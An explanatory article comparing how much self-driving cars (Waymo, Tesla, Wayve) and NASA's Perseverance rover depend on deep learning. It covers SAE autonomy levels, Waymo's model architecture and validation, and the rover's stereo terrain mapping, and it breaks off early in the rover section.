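# Deep learning in self-driving cars and Mars rovers, and how far their autonomy extends

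## What autonomy means for a car and for a rover

Self-driving cars and Mars rovers are vehicles that software drives at least part of the time. The best-known examples on public roads are the taxis of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, and the cars of Tesla, which sells driving software to private owners. The best-known on Mars are NASA's rovers Curiosity, which landed in 2012, and Perseverance, which landed in 2021. How much of the driving neural networks do, and how much people still do, varies a great deal among these vehicles, although people often cite all of them as deployments of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples. In everyday language, people use "autonomous", "self-driving" and "AI-driven" as synonyms, which makes these differences harder to see.

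### The driving task and its limits

For cars, the standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary document that engineers usually call J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers that publishes technical standards for vehicles.

Its central term is the dynamic driving task, which covers everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in road traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as a lane change, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. SAE International leaves out what it calls strategic functions, such as deciding when to travel and choosing destinations and waypoints. This omission seems harmless for a car, but it matters a lot for a rover.

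A system counts as driving automation only if it performs its part of the driving task on a sustained basis. This excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment, and old-fashioned cruise control, which holds its speed whatever happens on the road ahead. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task.

Nearly every such system has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work, such as types of road, weather, speed, time of day and a boundary on a map. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle designed to operate only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Much of the difficulty of driving without a person depends on the domain, so the claim that a vehicle can do it is weak unless the domain is known. Airport shuttles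 on enclosed tracks, for example, have run without drivers for decades, and they qualify for level 4, the second-highest level on the scale.

When a component fails or the vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, a person or the ADS must perform the fallback, which means either taking over the driving or bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle might park on the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing, but stopping in the lane can also meet the definition.

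### The SAE levels

SAE International sorts driving features into six levels according to who does which part of this work.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
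| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person on call | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The most important difference is between level 2 and level 4. At level 2 the software steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver, even if the software goes hours without a mistake. The software recognises only some of the things that matter on a road, so the driver has to notice the rest and correct the software as soon as it errs. At level 4 the ADS performs the whole driving task and the fallback within its domain, and anyone on board is a passenger. If a car using a level 4 motorway feature reaches the end of the motorway while the person in the driver's seat is asleep, the car must bring itself to a safe stop.

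At level 3, the person may stop watching the road but must stay ready to take over, with at least several seconds' notice. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes this from level 4 by why the car would prompt someone to drive. The car is roughly level 3 if the person must respond to stay safe, and level 4 if they must respond only to reach the destination.

New United Nations rules from January 2026, described in Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), allow level 2 assistance systems to start some manoeuvres themselves, including overtaking. The industry calls this "Level 2++", but legally it remains level 2, and the driver is responsible for a crash even if the software started the manoeuvre that caused it. Safety researchers object that people pay less attention the more the system does, so it may be unrealistic to expect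 them to take over instantly after a long period of passive watching. The objection seems right to the extent that the definition of level 2 gives drivers a duty without guaranteeing that they perform it.

Manufacturers assign the levels, and nobody measures them. SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could establish a feature's level, which expresses what its designers intended. A level 4 system is therefore still level 4 when it is on trial with a safety driver aboard, and a system designed for level 2 stays there even if it almost never needs correcting. A buyer can learn from the level who has to watch the road, but very little about how well the software drives.

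Waymo's taxi service is the usual example of level 4. Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* dates its start to 2020, includes Tesla among the makers of level 2 systems, and lists no level 5 system as of early 2026. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, also treats Waymo's cars as level 4. Level 4 cars can still involve people. The industry consortium AVSC (2026) describes remote assistance, in which a distant person advises the car while the software keeps driving, as an important support for vehicles at levels 4 and 5. If the system ever relied on that person to perform the fallback, it would be level 3.

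### Why the levels do not fit a rover

SAE International wrote its levels of driving automation for publicly accessible roads, and Mars has none. The levels could still be applied to a rover by reading "road" broadly, but the radio delay between Earth and Mars is harder to accommodate.

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the rover's operations. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 12.5 minutes to cover that distance. Someone on Earth who spotted a dangerous rock would be looking at a picture 12.5 minutes old, and a command to stop would take another 12.5 minutes to arrive, so nobody can supervise a rover the way a driver supervises a level 2 car.

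By elimination, the rover belongs at level 4, because no person can step in and the machine has to stop itself. Yet people have planned the routes of NASA's rovers for 28 years, marking waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart. SAE's scale would rank a rover near the top without counting this work, because the dynamic driving task excludes choosing waypoints.

European space engineers have their own scale, which ADE, a European space-robotics project, describes on its page *Autonomy in Space Systems*. At E1, operators on the ground control the spacecraft in real time. At E2 the spacecraft executes a plan that people made in advance, at E3 it adapts to events, and at E4 it makes and revises its own plans to reach a goal. This scale suits a rover better because it grades planning. It doesn't cover whether a driver must watch the road, which is the main question about a car.

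NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy more broadly as a system's ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. This does not settle whether a rover is autonomous, because NASA also counts personnel, facilities and procedures as parts of a system. The planners in California are external control if the system is the rover alone, but part of the system if it is the whole mission. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced ADS obeys its users' commands, and partly because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help.

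### Four questions for both machines

It is more useful to ask separately who chooses the goal, who plans the route, who steers around hazards moment by moment, and who recovers the vehicle when it is stuck. These jobs correspond fairly closely to separate categories in NASA's taxonomy: mission planning, motion planning, execution and control, and fault response.

A passenger can choose a car's goal by entering an address, while a team of scientists may have to agree on which outcrop a rover should visit. In a taxi fleet, software may also pick an empty car's next destination to serve the operator's purposes. Planning a route means choosing roads for a car and a path across open ground for a rover. Who plans the route can depend on the scale, because people may set the waypoints and let the software find a way between them. SAE's levels describe steering around hazards better than they describe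 choosing goals or planning routes.

The SAE levels mostly leave out recovery after a failure. SAE International gives the example of a level 4 delivery vehicle on a closed campus that has a failure and parks itself at the roadside. A remote driver then brings it back to its yard. The vehicle still counts as level 4 because it reached a minimal risk condition without help. NASA's notion of fault response also includes restoring the best possible configuration and operations after the fault.

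The answers to these questions can differ for the same vehicle and can change from one day to the next, so no single level of autonomy can describe them all.

### Two very different settings

According to NASA JPL, Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours on 10 December 2025, or about 100 metres an hour. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 246 metres in about nine seconds.

The rover is slow, but it would still move about 40 metres in the 25 minutes that a picture and a reply take to travel between Mars and Earth. A mobile network with a good signal carries a message in a few hundredths of a second, during which the car moves about a metre. That delay alone would not rule out driving a car remotely, but a remote driver also needs time to notice and react, and the signal can drop. Fong's NASA slides, *Autonomous Systems* (2018), list both kinds of reason for autonomy: decisions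 that must come faster than the communication link allows, and time-critical decisions that the vehicle must make on board. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020) makes the general point that moving analysis and planning on board shortens the time it takes to control the machine.

When in doubt, a rover can usually stop and wait for instructions, though it loses time. Stopping is a much better policy for a rover than for a car, which may create a new danger by stopping in traffic.

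Other road users account for most of the remaining difference. ADE distinguishes three sources of uncertainty for a robot: it sees only part of the world, its actions can have more than one result, and the world can change by itself. A rover faces plenty of the first two, since sand may hide a rock and a wheel may slip. The third has little effect on its driving, because boulders don't move. A car faces all three at once and has to predict what pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers will do.

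The rover faces easier traffic than the car but has far less computing power. Scharf (2026) reports in *Astrobiology in the Time of Artificial Intelligence* that Perseverance has two redundant main processors, each with 256 megabytes of working memory and able to run at least 400 million instructions a second, plus specialised chips for jobs such as computer vision. Makers of chips for automated driving advertise hundreds of trillions of simple operations a second. The units differ, so these figures don't give an exact ratio, but the gap is several powers of ten.

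A taxi operator can tow a car to a depot and replace a camera, but no one can bring a rover back from Mars for an upgrade. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) describes changing a spacecraft's hardware after launch as extremely challenging, if not impossible. Engineers can send new software to Mars, but it has to run on the rover's existing hardware.

### What a neural network is

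A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Its basic unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$ values are the inputs, the $w$ values are the weights, $b$ is one more adjustable number, and $f$ is the curve. Engineers arrange many such units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. "Deep" learning means there are many layers. For a camera image, the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the final output might be the estimated probability that the image contains a pedestrian.

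At first the weights are more or less random and the output is worthless. To train the network, engineers show it an image for which they already know the right answer, and compute the error $L$, a number that grows as the output gets further from that answer. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. Every weight moves a little in the direction that reduces it:

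$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The small number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Repeating this step over a huge collection of examples may make the network very good at telling pedestrians from lamp posts, including in images it wasn't trained on. Scharf traces the ingredients of deep learning back to an artificial neuron of 1959 and a mathematical basis for backpropagation in 1970. Hardware and software made deep networks practical on a wide scale only in the 2010s.

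At no point does anyone write down what a pedestrian looks like. A conventional program might contain the rule "if the slope exceeds 20 degrees, mark the ground as impassable", and an engineer can read that rule, dispute the 20 and change it. A trained network has millions of weights, and usually no single one of them means anything to a reader. Its behaviour follows from the examples and the training procedure. If the examples contain few people in wheelchairs, the network may do badly with wheelchairs, and no faulty line of code will exist for anyone to find. The usual repair is to add examples and train again, which can shift the network's behaviour in other cases too. (Learning normally happens before release. The weights in a car on the road typically stay fixed until the next software update.)

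Deep learning is attractive because some behaviour is hard to specify. Ono and colleagues point out that conventional spacecraft engineering assumes people can specify a system's behaviour fully in advance, which fails in unknown environments. The same is arguably true of a busy junction. But engineers cannot check a learned component line by line against a specification, so they must judge it largely by testing it.

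### Autonomous without learning, and learned without autonomy

Fong says that autonomy is not artificial intelligence, though an autonomous system may use AI. NASA's Viking landers, for example, were autonomous without a neural network. When they reached Mars in 1976, a round-trip signal took some 40 minutes, while the descent from the top of the atmosphere to the ground took about seven. Scharf recounts that the onboard system handled the whole descent alone, using live radar to update its estimates of speed and position and controlling the thrusters. It followed rules that engineers had written beforehand. ENav, the path-planning software that Perseverance uses to steer itself, is also autonomous but not learned.

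In December 2025, a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text together, chose waypoints for two of Perseverance's drives. The model ran on Earth, and engineers tested the resulting commands on a virtual replica of the rover before sending anything to Mars. The model planned the route but did not control the rover, and people could have rejected its plan at any time before transmission.

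## What neural networks do in a self-driving car

The neural networks in a self-driving car run on board and are in use the whole time it drives, whereas the model that chose Perseverance's waypoints ran on Earth. The car's networks turn sensor readings into a description of the street, predict what other road users will do, and propose a path for the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes how the company's networks divide this work, but outsiders cannot inspect the software to confirm the description.

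### From ALVINN to separate modules

Researchers steered vehicles with neural networks long before Waymo existed. ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described in 1989, was a three-layer network with only 29 units in its middle layer. It took in a coarse camera image and laser range finder readings and produced a steering direction. It could follow a road but could not handle traffic lights or pedestrians.

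Most self-driving projects of the 2010s split driving into stages. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, list the stages as four questions: where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next, and what it should do. Engineers built separate software for each stage, using neural networks for some of the work and hand-written code for much of the rest. According to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, most self-driving software in 2017 consisted of huge hand-written programs meant to cover every unusual case, such as getting around a double-parked car.

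Waymo, which began in 2009 as a Google project, had one model for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turned green. It gradually moved to fewer, larger models. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo explains that the small modules became impossible to maintain at scale, and that large models do better when the data, rather than engineers' assumptions, determine what is relevant.

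### What the car measures

Suppose a Waymo taxi is driving past parked cars at 13 metres a second (about 47 kilometres an hour). Its cameras work badly in darkness and glare, but they record the colour and fine detail that the software needs to read signs and traffic lights. Its lidar sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them. Its radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog, rain and snow, and measures speed directly from the change in frequency of the returning wave. The car also has microphones, which Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* calls external audio receivers.

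Waymo also supplies a detailed map as an input, which it prepares in advance and keeps updating. The map helps most where visibility is poor or the road layout is complicated. It also frees computing capacity for whatever is new on the street, such as a temporary stop sign.

All of this feeds a computer in the boot. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a system that handles 13 cameras at once and makes its driving decisions entirely on board, within milliseconds. Its custom chips do the early processing of sensor data and can perform more than 1,000 trillion simple operations a second. The computer has two halves that normally share the work. If one fails, the other takes over, because the car has no human driver to do so.

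### A fast encoder and a slower language model

Waymo derives the software in its cars from a large neural network called the Waymo Foundation Model. Two of the model's parts, a sensor fusion encoder and a driving vision-language model, interpret the scene. A third part, the world decoder, uses their output to predict and plan.

The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in a talk covered by Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) that each type of sensor has its own encoder, and that the system then fuses the results into a single view. The output includes explicit objects, such as a pedestrian at a certain position, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning nobody chose in advance. The network learned them in training because they were useful for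 driving.

Timothy B. Lee suggests in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that these embeddings resemble the ones in MoST, a Waymo research system from 2024. MoST computes a list of numbers for each object in the scene. Some might distinguish a fire truck from a tree trunk, while others might capture the position of a pedestrian's head, arms and legs. The angle of a pedestrian's head can be a good clue to whether they are about to cross, but an engineer listing object properties by hand might not think to include it.

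Dolgov gave Lee the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where milliseconds matter. The distance a car needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ is the delay before it brakes and $a$ is its deceleration. Say a child steps out 18 metres ahead of the taxi, and the brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second every second. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from Waymo.) Braking alone takes about 12 metres. With a delay of 0.2 seconds the car stops after 14.7 metres, just over three metres short of the child. With a delay of one second it covers 13 metres before it starts to brake, and it hits the child at about 36 kilometres an hour.

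This is why Waymo does not leave such reactions to a vision-language model. Waymo says these models are too slow for real-time control. They typically produce their output one piece at a time, so their response times can be long and unpredictable. They are also poor at judging exactly where things are.

Vision-language models are much better at working out what an unusual scene means. Waymo trained its driving vision-language model using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and then adapted it to Waymo's own driving data. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside the fire may be clear, so a system that looked only for obstacles could drive past the flames. The vision-language model can signal the danger, prompting the car to turn around or take another route. The car must also understand what a police officer's gestures mean when the officer is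 directing traffic at a crash.

The division between the fast encoder and the slow model works well when an event is either urgent or strange, but it may work less well when an event is both, such as a barbecue grill falling off a truck, one of Vanhoucke's examples of rare events. The slow model may not produce anything useful before the car has to react, so the fast encoder probably has to recognise the grill as an obstacle without much help.

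It isn't clear exactly when this design reached the taxis. In 2024 Waymo described the Foundation Model as the architecture of its next generation of AI. In August 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) still described the company as trying out generative AI. By December Waymo was presenting the Foundation Model as the basis of the system on the road.

### Predicting and proposing

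The world decoder takes the output of both the encoder and the vision-language model. It predicts how other road users will behave and generates trajectories for the car, which are paths with a position for each moment. It handles both tasks because the car's movements and other road users' behavior affect each other. For example, whether a driver waiting to pull out goes or waits may depend on whether the car slows down.

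Waymo's research gives one way of handling this. MotionLM (2023), which Vanhoucke presents, treats driving as a conversation and trajectories as sentences. The "words" are small movements, and the network predicts them one step at a time, much as a language model predicts the next word of a text:

$$p(m_1, \dots, m_T \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(m_t \mid m_1, \dots, m_{t-1}, s)$$

Here $s$ is the scene and $m_t$ is the set of all road users' movements at step $t$. Each step depends on everyone's earlier movements, so the network can represent one driver reacting to another. It can also produce several possible futures for the same street, each with a probability. MotionLM is a research system, and the decoder in the taxis may work differently.

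### How the onboard validation layer checks a trajectory

A separate onboard validation layer checks each trajectory from the learned model before it reaches the steering and brakes. Waymo's December 2025 post disclosed little more than the layer's existence, and bengravell, who wrote a public summary of the post, presumed that the layer involved no learning. Waymo has since described the layer as an AI-based safety system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. If a path would break a limit or risk a collision, the layer is supposed to block it.

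A validation layer can use simple physics to check a plan to brake. To stop within a distance $d$, a car travelling at speed $v$ must decelerate at $v^2/2d$ or more. For the taxi at 13 metres a second and a child 18 metres away, that is 4.7 metres per second squared, which good tyres on a dry road can manage. If the child is 10 metres away, it is almost 8.5, more than the 7 assumed above, so braking alone will fail and the car needs another plan. The check doesn't require anyone to understand how the network arrived at its plan, which is why a validation layer helps in arguing that the whole car is safe.

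The check can be no more reliable than the information it uses. Waymo calls the layer independent, but it also says that the world decoder produces signals for validating trajectories, and that the model's explicit objects help with validation while the car is driving. If the layer relies on the same encoder as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian the encoder misses. Waymo has not explained in either account how much perception the layer and the planner share, or what the car does when the layer rejects a trajectory.

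### Large teachers and small students

The full Foundation Model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains large "teacher" models and transfers what they learn to smaller "student" models, a technique called distillation.

In ordinary training, the right answer for a scene might be "slow down", because that is what the driver in the recording did. In distillation the student learns from the teacher's whole set of probabilities. The teacher might give 70 per cent to slowing down, 25 per cent to changing lanes and 5 per cent to carrying on. This tells the student more than the single answer does, since it shows that changing lanes was a reasonable alternative and carrying on was not. In a common form of the method, training minimises

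$$L = \sum_x D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)\;\|\;p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a scene and $D$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Waymo does not give its own formula.

Waymo claims that distillation keeps the superior performance of the large models, and that students trained this way improve faster with scale. But a small model has less capacity than its teacher, and it could match the teacher on ordinary streets while losing some of its skill in rare situations. Those situations contribute little to the total error, so an average could hide the loss. Engineers have to test the student, however good the teacher is, because the student drives the car.

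### Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo adapts the Foundation Model to three jobs, each with its own teacher and student models. The Driver drives the car, the Simulator generates virtual traffic for it to practice in, and the Critic evaluates its driving.

A network can learn a good deal by copying recorded driving, but recordings contain few near-crashes, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. It can also imitate the general look of good driving while getting something important wrong. In Vanhoucke's slides, a model that simulates traffic and was trained to copy drivers comes too close to a pedestrian, but it yields after further training on preferences between possible behaviours.

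Reinforcement learning deals with this by letting the network act and adjusting it according to the results. The Driver makes a move in simulation, the simulated traffic responds, and the Driver receives a reward or a penalty. Training then changes the weights to make moves that led to higher total reward more likely. This requires a closed-loop simulation, in which other vehicles react to what the Driver does. In a replayed recording, a car that cut across three lanes will do so the same way whether the Driver brakes, swerves or does nothing.

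Waymo also improves the Driver through a slower loop that uses data from its real fleet. The Critic searches driving logs for poor behaviour, including dangerous driving, traffic violations and jerky braking. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and trains the Driver on them. It then tests the result in simulation and uses the Critic to check the fix. A new version goes to the cars only after passing the company's safety process. Waymo used to rely mainly on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover.

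Waymo says that without a strong Critic, the Driver could end up evaluating itself. Some of that risk remains when the Critic derives from the same Foundation Model as the Driver and Simulator. For example, if the shared model poorly represents how people on mobility scooters move, the Simulator may generate unrealistic scooters, the Driver may learn to handle those, and the Critic may rate its driving as good. Evidence from outside these systems, such as real crashes, public complaints and human review, can expose such an error. Waymo uses expert judgement and feedback from riders and communities alongside its automated tools, but doesn't say how often they overrule the Critic.

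### What a generated scene can test

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that generates scenes for the Simulator. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Building on Genie 3 lets engineers simulate situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo trained the World Model further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, since its cars use both.

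Engineers can control a simulated scene by changing how the Waymo car drives, by rearranging the road and its traffic, or by describing what they want in words. Changing the car's driving lets them replay a real event to see what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. Older methods reconstruct the scene from recorded images, and the picture degrades when the car strays too far from its original route, because no camera recorded the street from there. The World Model fills in the missing views. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

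Generated scenes help engineers find failures. If the Driver heads towards a simulated elephant, engineers have found a problem worth fixing, even if the elephant is imperfect. They can also compare two versions of the software in exactly the same situation, which is almost impossible on a real street.

Success in a generated scene is harder to interpret. The lidar data for a flooded street come from a network's prediction of what lidar would record, so if the prediction is wrong, the Driver may pass a test that doesn't match real conditions. The dashcam conversions partly share this weakness, because the video is real but the lidar data are still predicted. A thousand simulated tornadoes can show how the Driver handles those tornadoes, but not how many it will meet in a year. Engineers can also test only the scenes they think of or have a way to search for. Waymo describes the World Model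 as hyper-realistic and illustrates it with videos, but its announcement includes no measurements of how closely the generated sensor data match real data.

### Modular, end-to-end and mixed designs

Companies often advertise their software as "end-to-end", a term that can mean two things. Dragomir Anguelov, Waymo's head of research, points out that it properly describes how engineers train a system, and that they can also train a system with several parts end-to-end.

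The difference is easiest to see from a single weight $w$ in the part of the network that does the perceiving. Let $z$ be what the perceiving part passes to the planning part, $y$ the trajectory that comes out, and $L$ the error in that trajectory. The effect of the weight on the error is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}$$

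In a modular system, engineers decide what $z$ contains, perhaps a list of objects with their positions and speeds. They build or train each part separately, so a bad trajectory doesn't directly affect $w$. The perceiving part learns only to produce correct lists, even if some errors matter far more for driving than others.

End-to-end training propagates the error in the trajectory back through the whole chain, so it adjusts $w$ as well. In a pure end-to-end design, the network turns sensor data into driving actions, and its intermediate values don't have to be interpretable. EMMA, which Waymo researchers published in 2024, comes close to this. This single model, based on Gemini, takes camera images, the car's recent movements and a command such as "turn left", and predicts the car's future positions. It can also output objects and a road layout. The researchers reported that it was poor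 at spatial reasoning and expensive to run, and it remained a research prototype.

A mixed design trains several parts together but gives each a known job and some readable outputs. In the Waymo Foundation Model, which uses this design, embeddings pass between the parts and training signals flow back through all of them. The model also outputs objects, their properties and the road layout in a form that engineers and other software can use.

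### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software has used end-to-end neural networks since version 12. The version sold to private owners still requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a page about a talk by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describes a single end-to-end network that uses cameras but no lidar, radar or high-definition maps. The network also receives ordinary navigation maps and data on the car's own motion, according to Teslarati's account of a presentation Elluswamy gave in 2025.

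Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving in November 2026. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into a form the rest can use. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and uses the same one in its cars, robotaxis and humanoid robot. The network also now chooses the start and end of a route based on the preferences of Tesla's fleet, and Tesla plans to extend this to the whole trip.

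Tesla says the new encoder improved the rate of critical interventions, when a person has to step in, by a factor of 25. Faisal (2026) notes in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that the company has published neither the underlying rate nor the data. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said the network has about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, but techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* points out that Tesla has not released the numbers.

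Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, sells its driving software to carmakers such as Nissan. It trains one large network to handle the whole driving task, and argues that this approach adapts more easily to new cities. Its own diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system". Lee could find no details of how this works, but Wayve wrote in 2024 about an "Emergency Reflex" that could use additional types of sensor. This sounded to him a little like Waymo's sensor fusion encoder. He suspects that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all exaggerate their differences, and that without this encoder Waymo's design would look much like the other two.

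### Whether the software should list objects

The practical disagreement is over how much of the system's internal workings people should be able to read. Explicit objects make mistakes easier to find. If engineers know that four pedestrians were at a junction, they can check whether the encoder detected all four. If a car brakes for no reason, they can see whether it detected an obstacle that wasn't there or planned badly on a clear road. Simulation also needs less computation with objects, because the software can move them around a map without generating every pixel. Objects also let the Critic measure things like the gap between the car and a cyclist.

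Tesla objects that a list of objects throws information away. Elluswamy gives the example of an animal on the road, which may intend to cross or to stay where it is. An entry reading "animal, 12 metres ahead, not moving" leaves out the posture that would help to tell these apart, and a planner that receives only the list cannot recover it. He also argues that human values are hard to write down as rules. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* recounts his example of a puddle that a car could avoid by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to splashing through the water and another to crossing the line, whereas a network can learn the trade-off from how people drive. A network trained this way can also learn people's bad driving habits.

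Waymo accepts much of the point about lost information. Dolgov told Lee that nobody can simply list variables sufficient for good driving, which is why the parts of Waymo's model exchange embeddings as well as objects. But the embeddings weaken Waymo's argument about checking. The decoder can respond to information in them that isn't in the list of objects, so engineers could confirm that every object was correct and still not know why the car slowed down.

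An end-to-end network can also have readable outputs. Tesla has built tools that reconstruct a 3D scene from its network, and it previously showed drivers the vehicles and lane lines that the software had detected. Version 15 replaces that display with generated video of the car and its surroundings. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports a noticeable lag in this video, which Musk attributed to limited computing power. A cyclist in the video is some evidence that the network detected one, but it doesn't prove that the cyclist influenced the planned path. The same is true of an object in Waymo's list, but Waymo's software has the advantage of also using the objects to check trajectories during the drive.

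Supporters of the simpler design also argue from the history of AI. Simple systems with more data and computing power have often overtaken systems that had people's own knowledge built into them, a pattern researchers call the Bitter Lesson. On this view, Waymo's separate parts help now but will eventually hold it back. Anguelov replies that Waymo will use whatever works best, and he acknowledges that there is no consensus on whether a system should have a few large components or just one.

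Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has more experience running driverless services than its rivals, so his view deserves some weight. But the weaknesses reported for EMMA date from 2024, and Axios gives no test results for anything newer. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, because they reward years of testing and driving data that newer companies lack.

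### Cameras against lidar

Musk made Tesla's case for cameras in 2021, arguing that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution (quoted by Contrary Research). Cost is the other main consideration. ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026) points out that extra sensors add wiring and weight as well as the price of the parts, and that each additional component can break.

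Dolgov concedes that people can drive by sight, and that cameras are a reasonable choice for a system that assists a driver or roughly matches one. But he claims that progress with weaker sensors levels off before a car becomes much safer than a human. He showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera recorded almost nothing while the lidar clearly detected a pedestrian at the roadside. More training cannot enable a network to detect a pedestrian from an image that contains no trace of them. A US federal inquiry is examining how Tesla's system performs in similarly poor visibility.

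The comparison with human eyes therefore supports less than Musk suggests. It shows that driving by sight is possible at a human level of safety, but people also crash in fog and glare. A camera-only car could still be safer than a person because it never gets tired or distracted, and it could slow down when it cannot see. How much these advantages would improve safety has to be measured.

Even with better sensors, software still has to interpret what they detect. ASCII.jp describes an image from a Waymo talk in which a red balloon floats in front of a traffic light. A recognition system could mistake the balloon for a red signal. Lidar could help by showing that the balloon is closer than the light, but the software would still have to work out what the object is.

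Thirumalai says that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three types of sensor than with one or more removed. This is the right kind of experiment because it varies the sensors within one company, but Axios reports no figures from it. Comparing Waymo's record with Tesla's cannot isolate the effect of lidar, since the companies also differ in their maps, their software and where they operate. Prices may settle part of the dispute. Dolgov says that each generation of Waymo's hardware, now in its sixth, has cut the cost drastically.

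### What people still write, and what remains undisclosed

Waymo says its onboard computer is built mainly for machine learning, but conventional software still coordinates tasks, moves data and keeps logs. People also shape what the networks learn by defining the categories of object, deciding what earns a reward in simulation, and setting the standard a new version must meet before release. The validation layer uses traffic laws and physical limits that come from outside the training data, though Waymo hasn't disclosed how much of the layer is written rules and how much is learned.

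Waymo's accounts also do not include the size of the models in its cars, how often the vision-language model produces a new signal, or how often the validation layer rejects a trajectory. The rejection rate would be especially useful for judging the system, because it would show how often the learned planner proposes a trajectory that Waymo considers unacceptable.

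## How the Perseverance rover steers itself

Perseverance's driving software uses geometry and search to describe the terrain and plan a path through it, without deep learning. Engineers wrote its rules and set its limits by hand. In Waymo's cars, neural networks produce both the description of the street and the path through it.

Perseverance's self-driving system is called AutoNav, and the part that picks the path is ENav, short for Enhanced Navigation. *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) described the design before launch. Masahiro Ono of JPL and his colleagues published a fuller account in November 2025, which IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) summarises.

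### From two photographs to a height map

Each planning cycle starts with a pair of photographs from two navigation cameras, mounted side by side on the rover's mast. A rock appears in a slightly different column of each image, and the size of that shift gives its distance:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance to the rock, $B$ is the distance between the cameras, $f$ is their focal length in pixels, and $d$ is the shift, also in pixels. To find $d$, the software takes a small window of pixels from the left image and searches the same row of the right image for the best match. A distant rock shifts much less than a nearby one, so a matching error of one pixel causes a larger error in its estimated distance.

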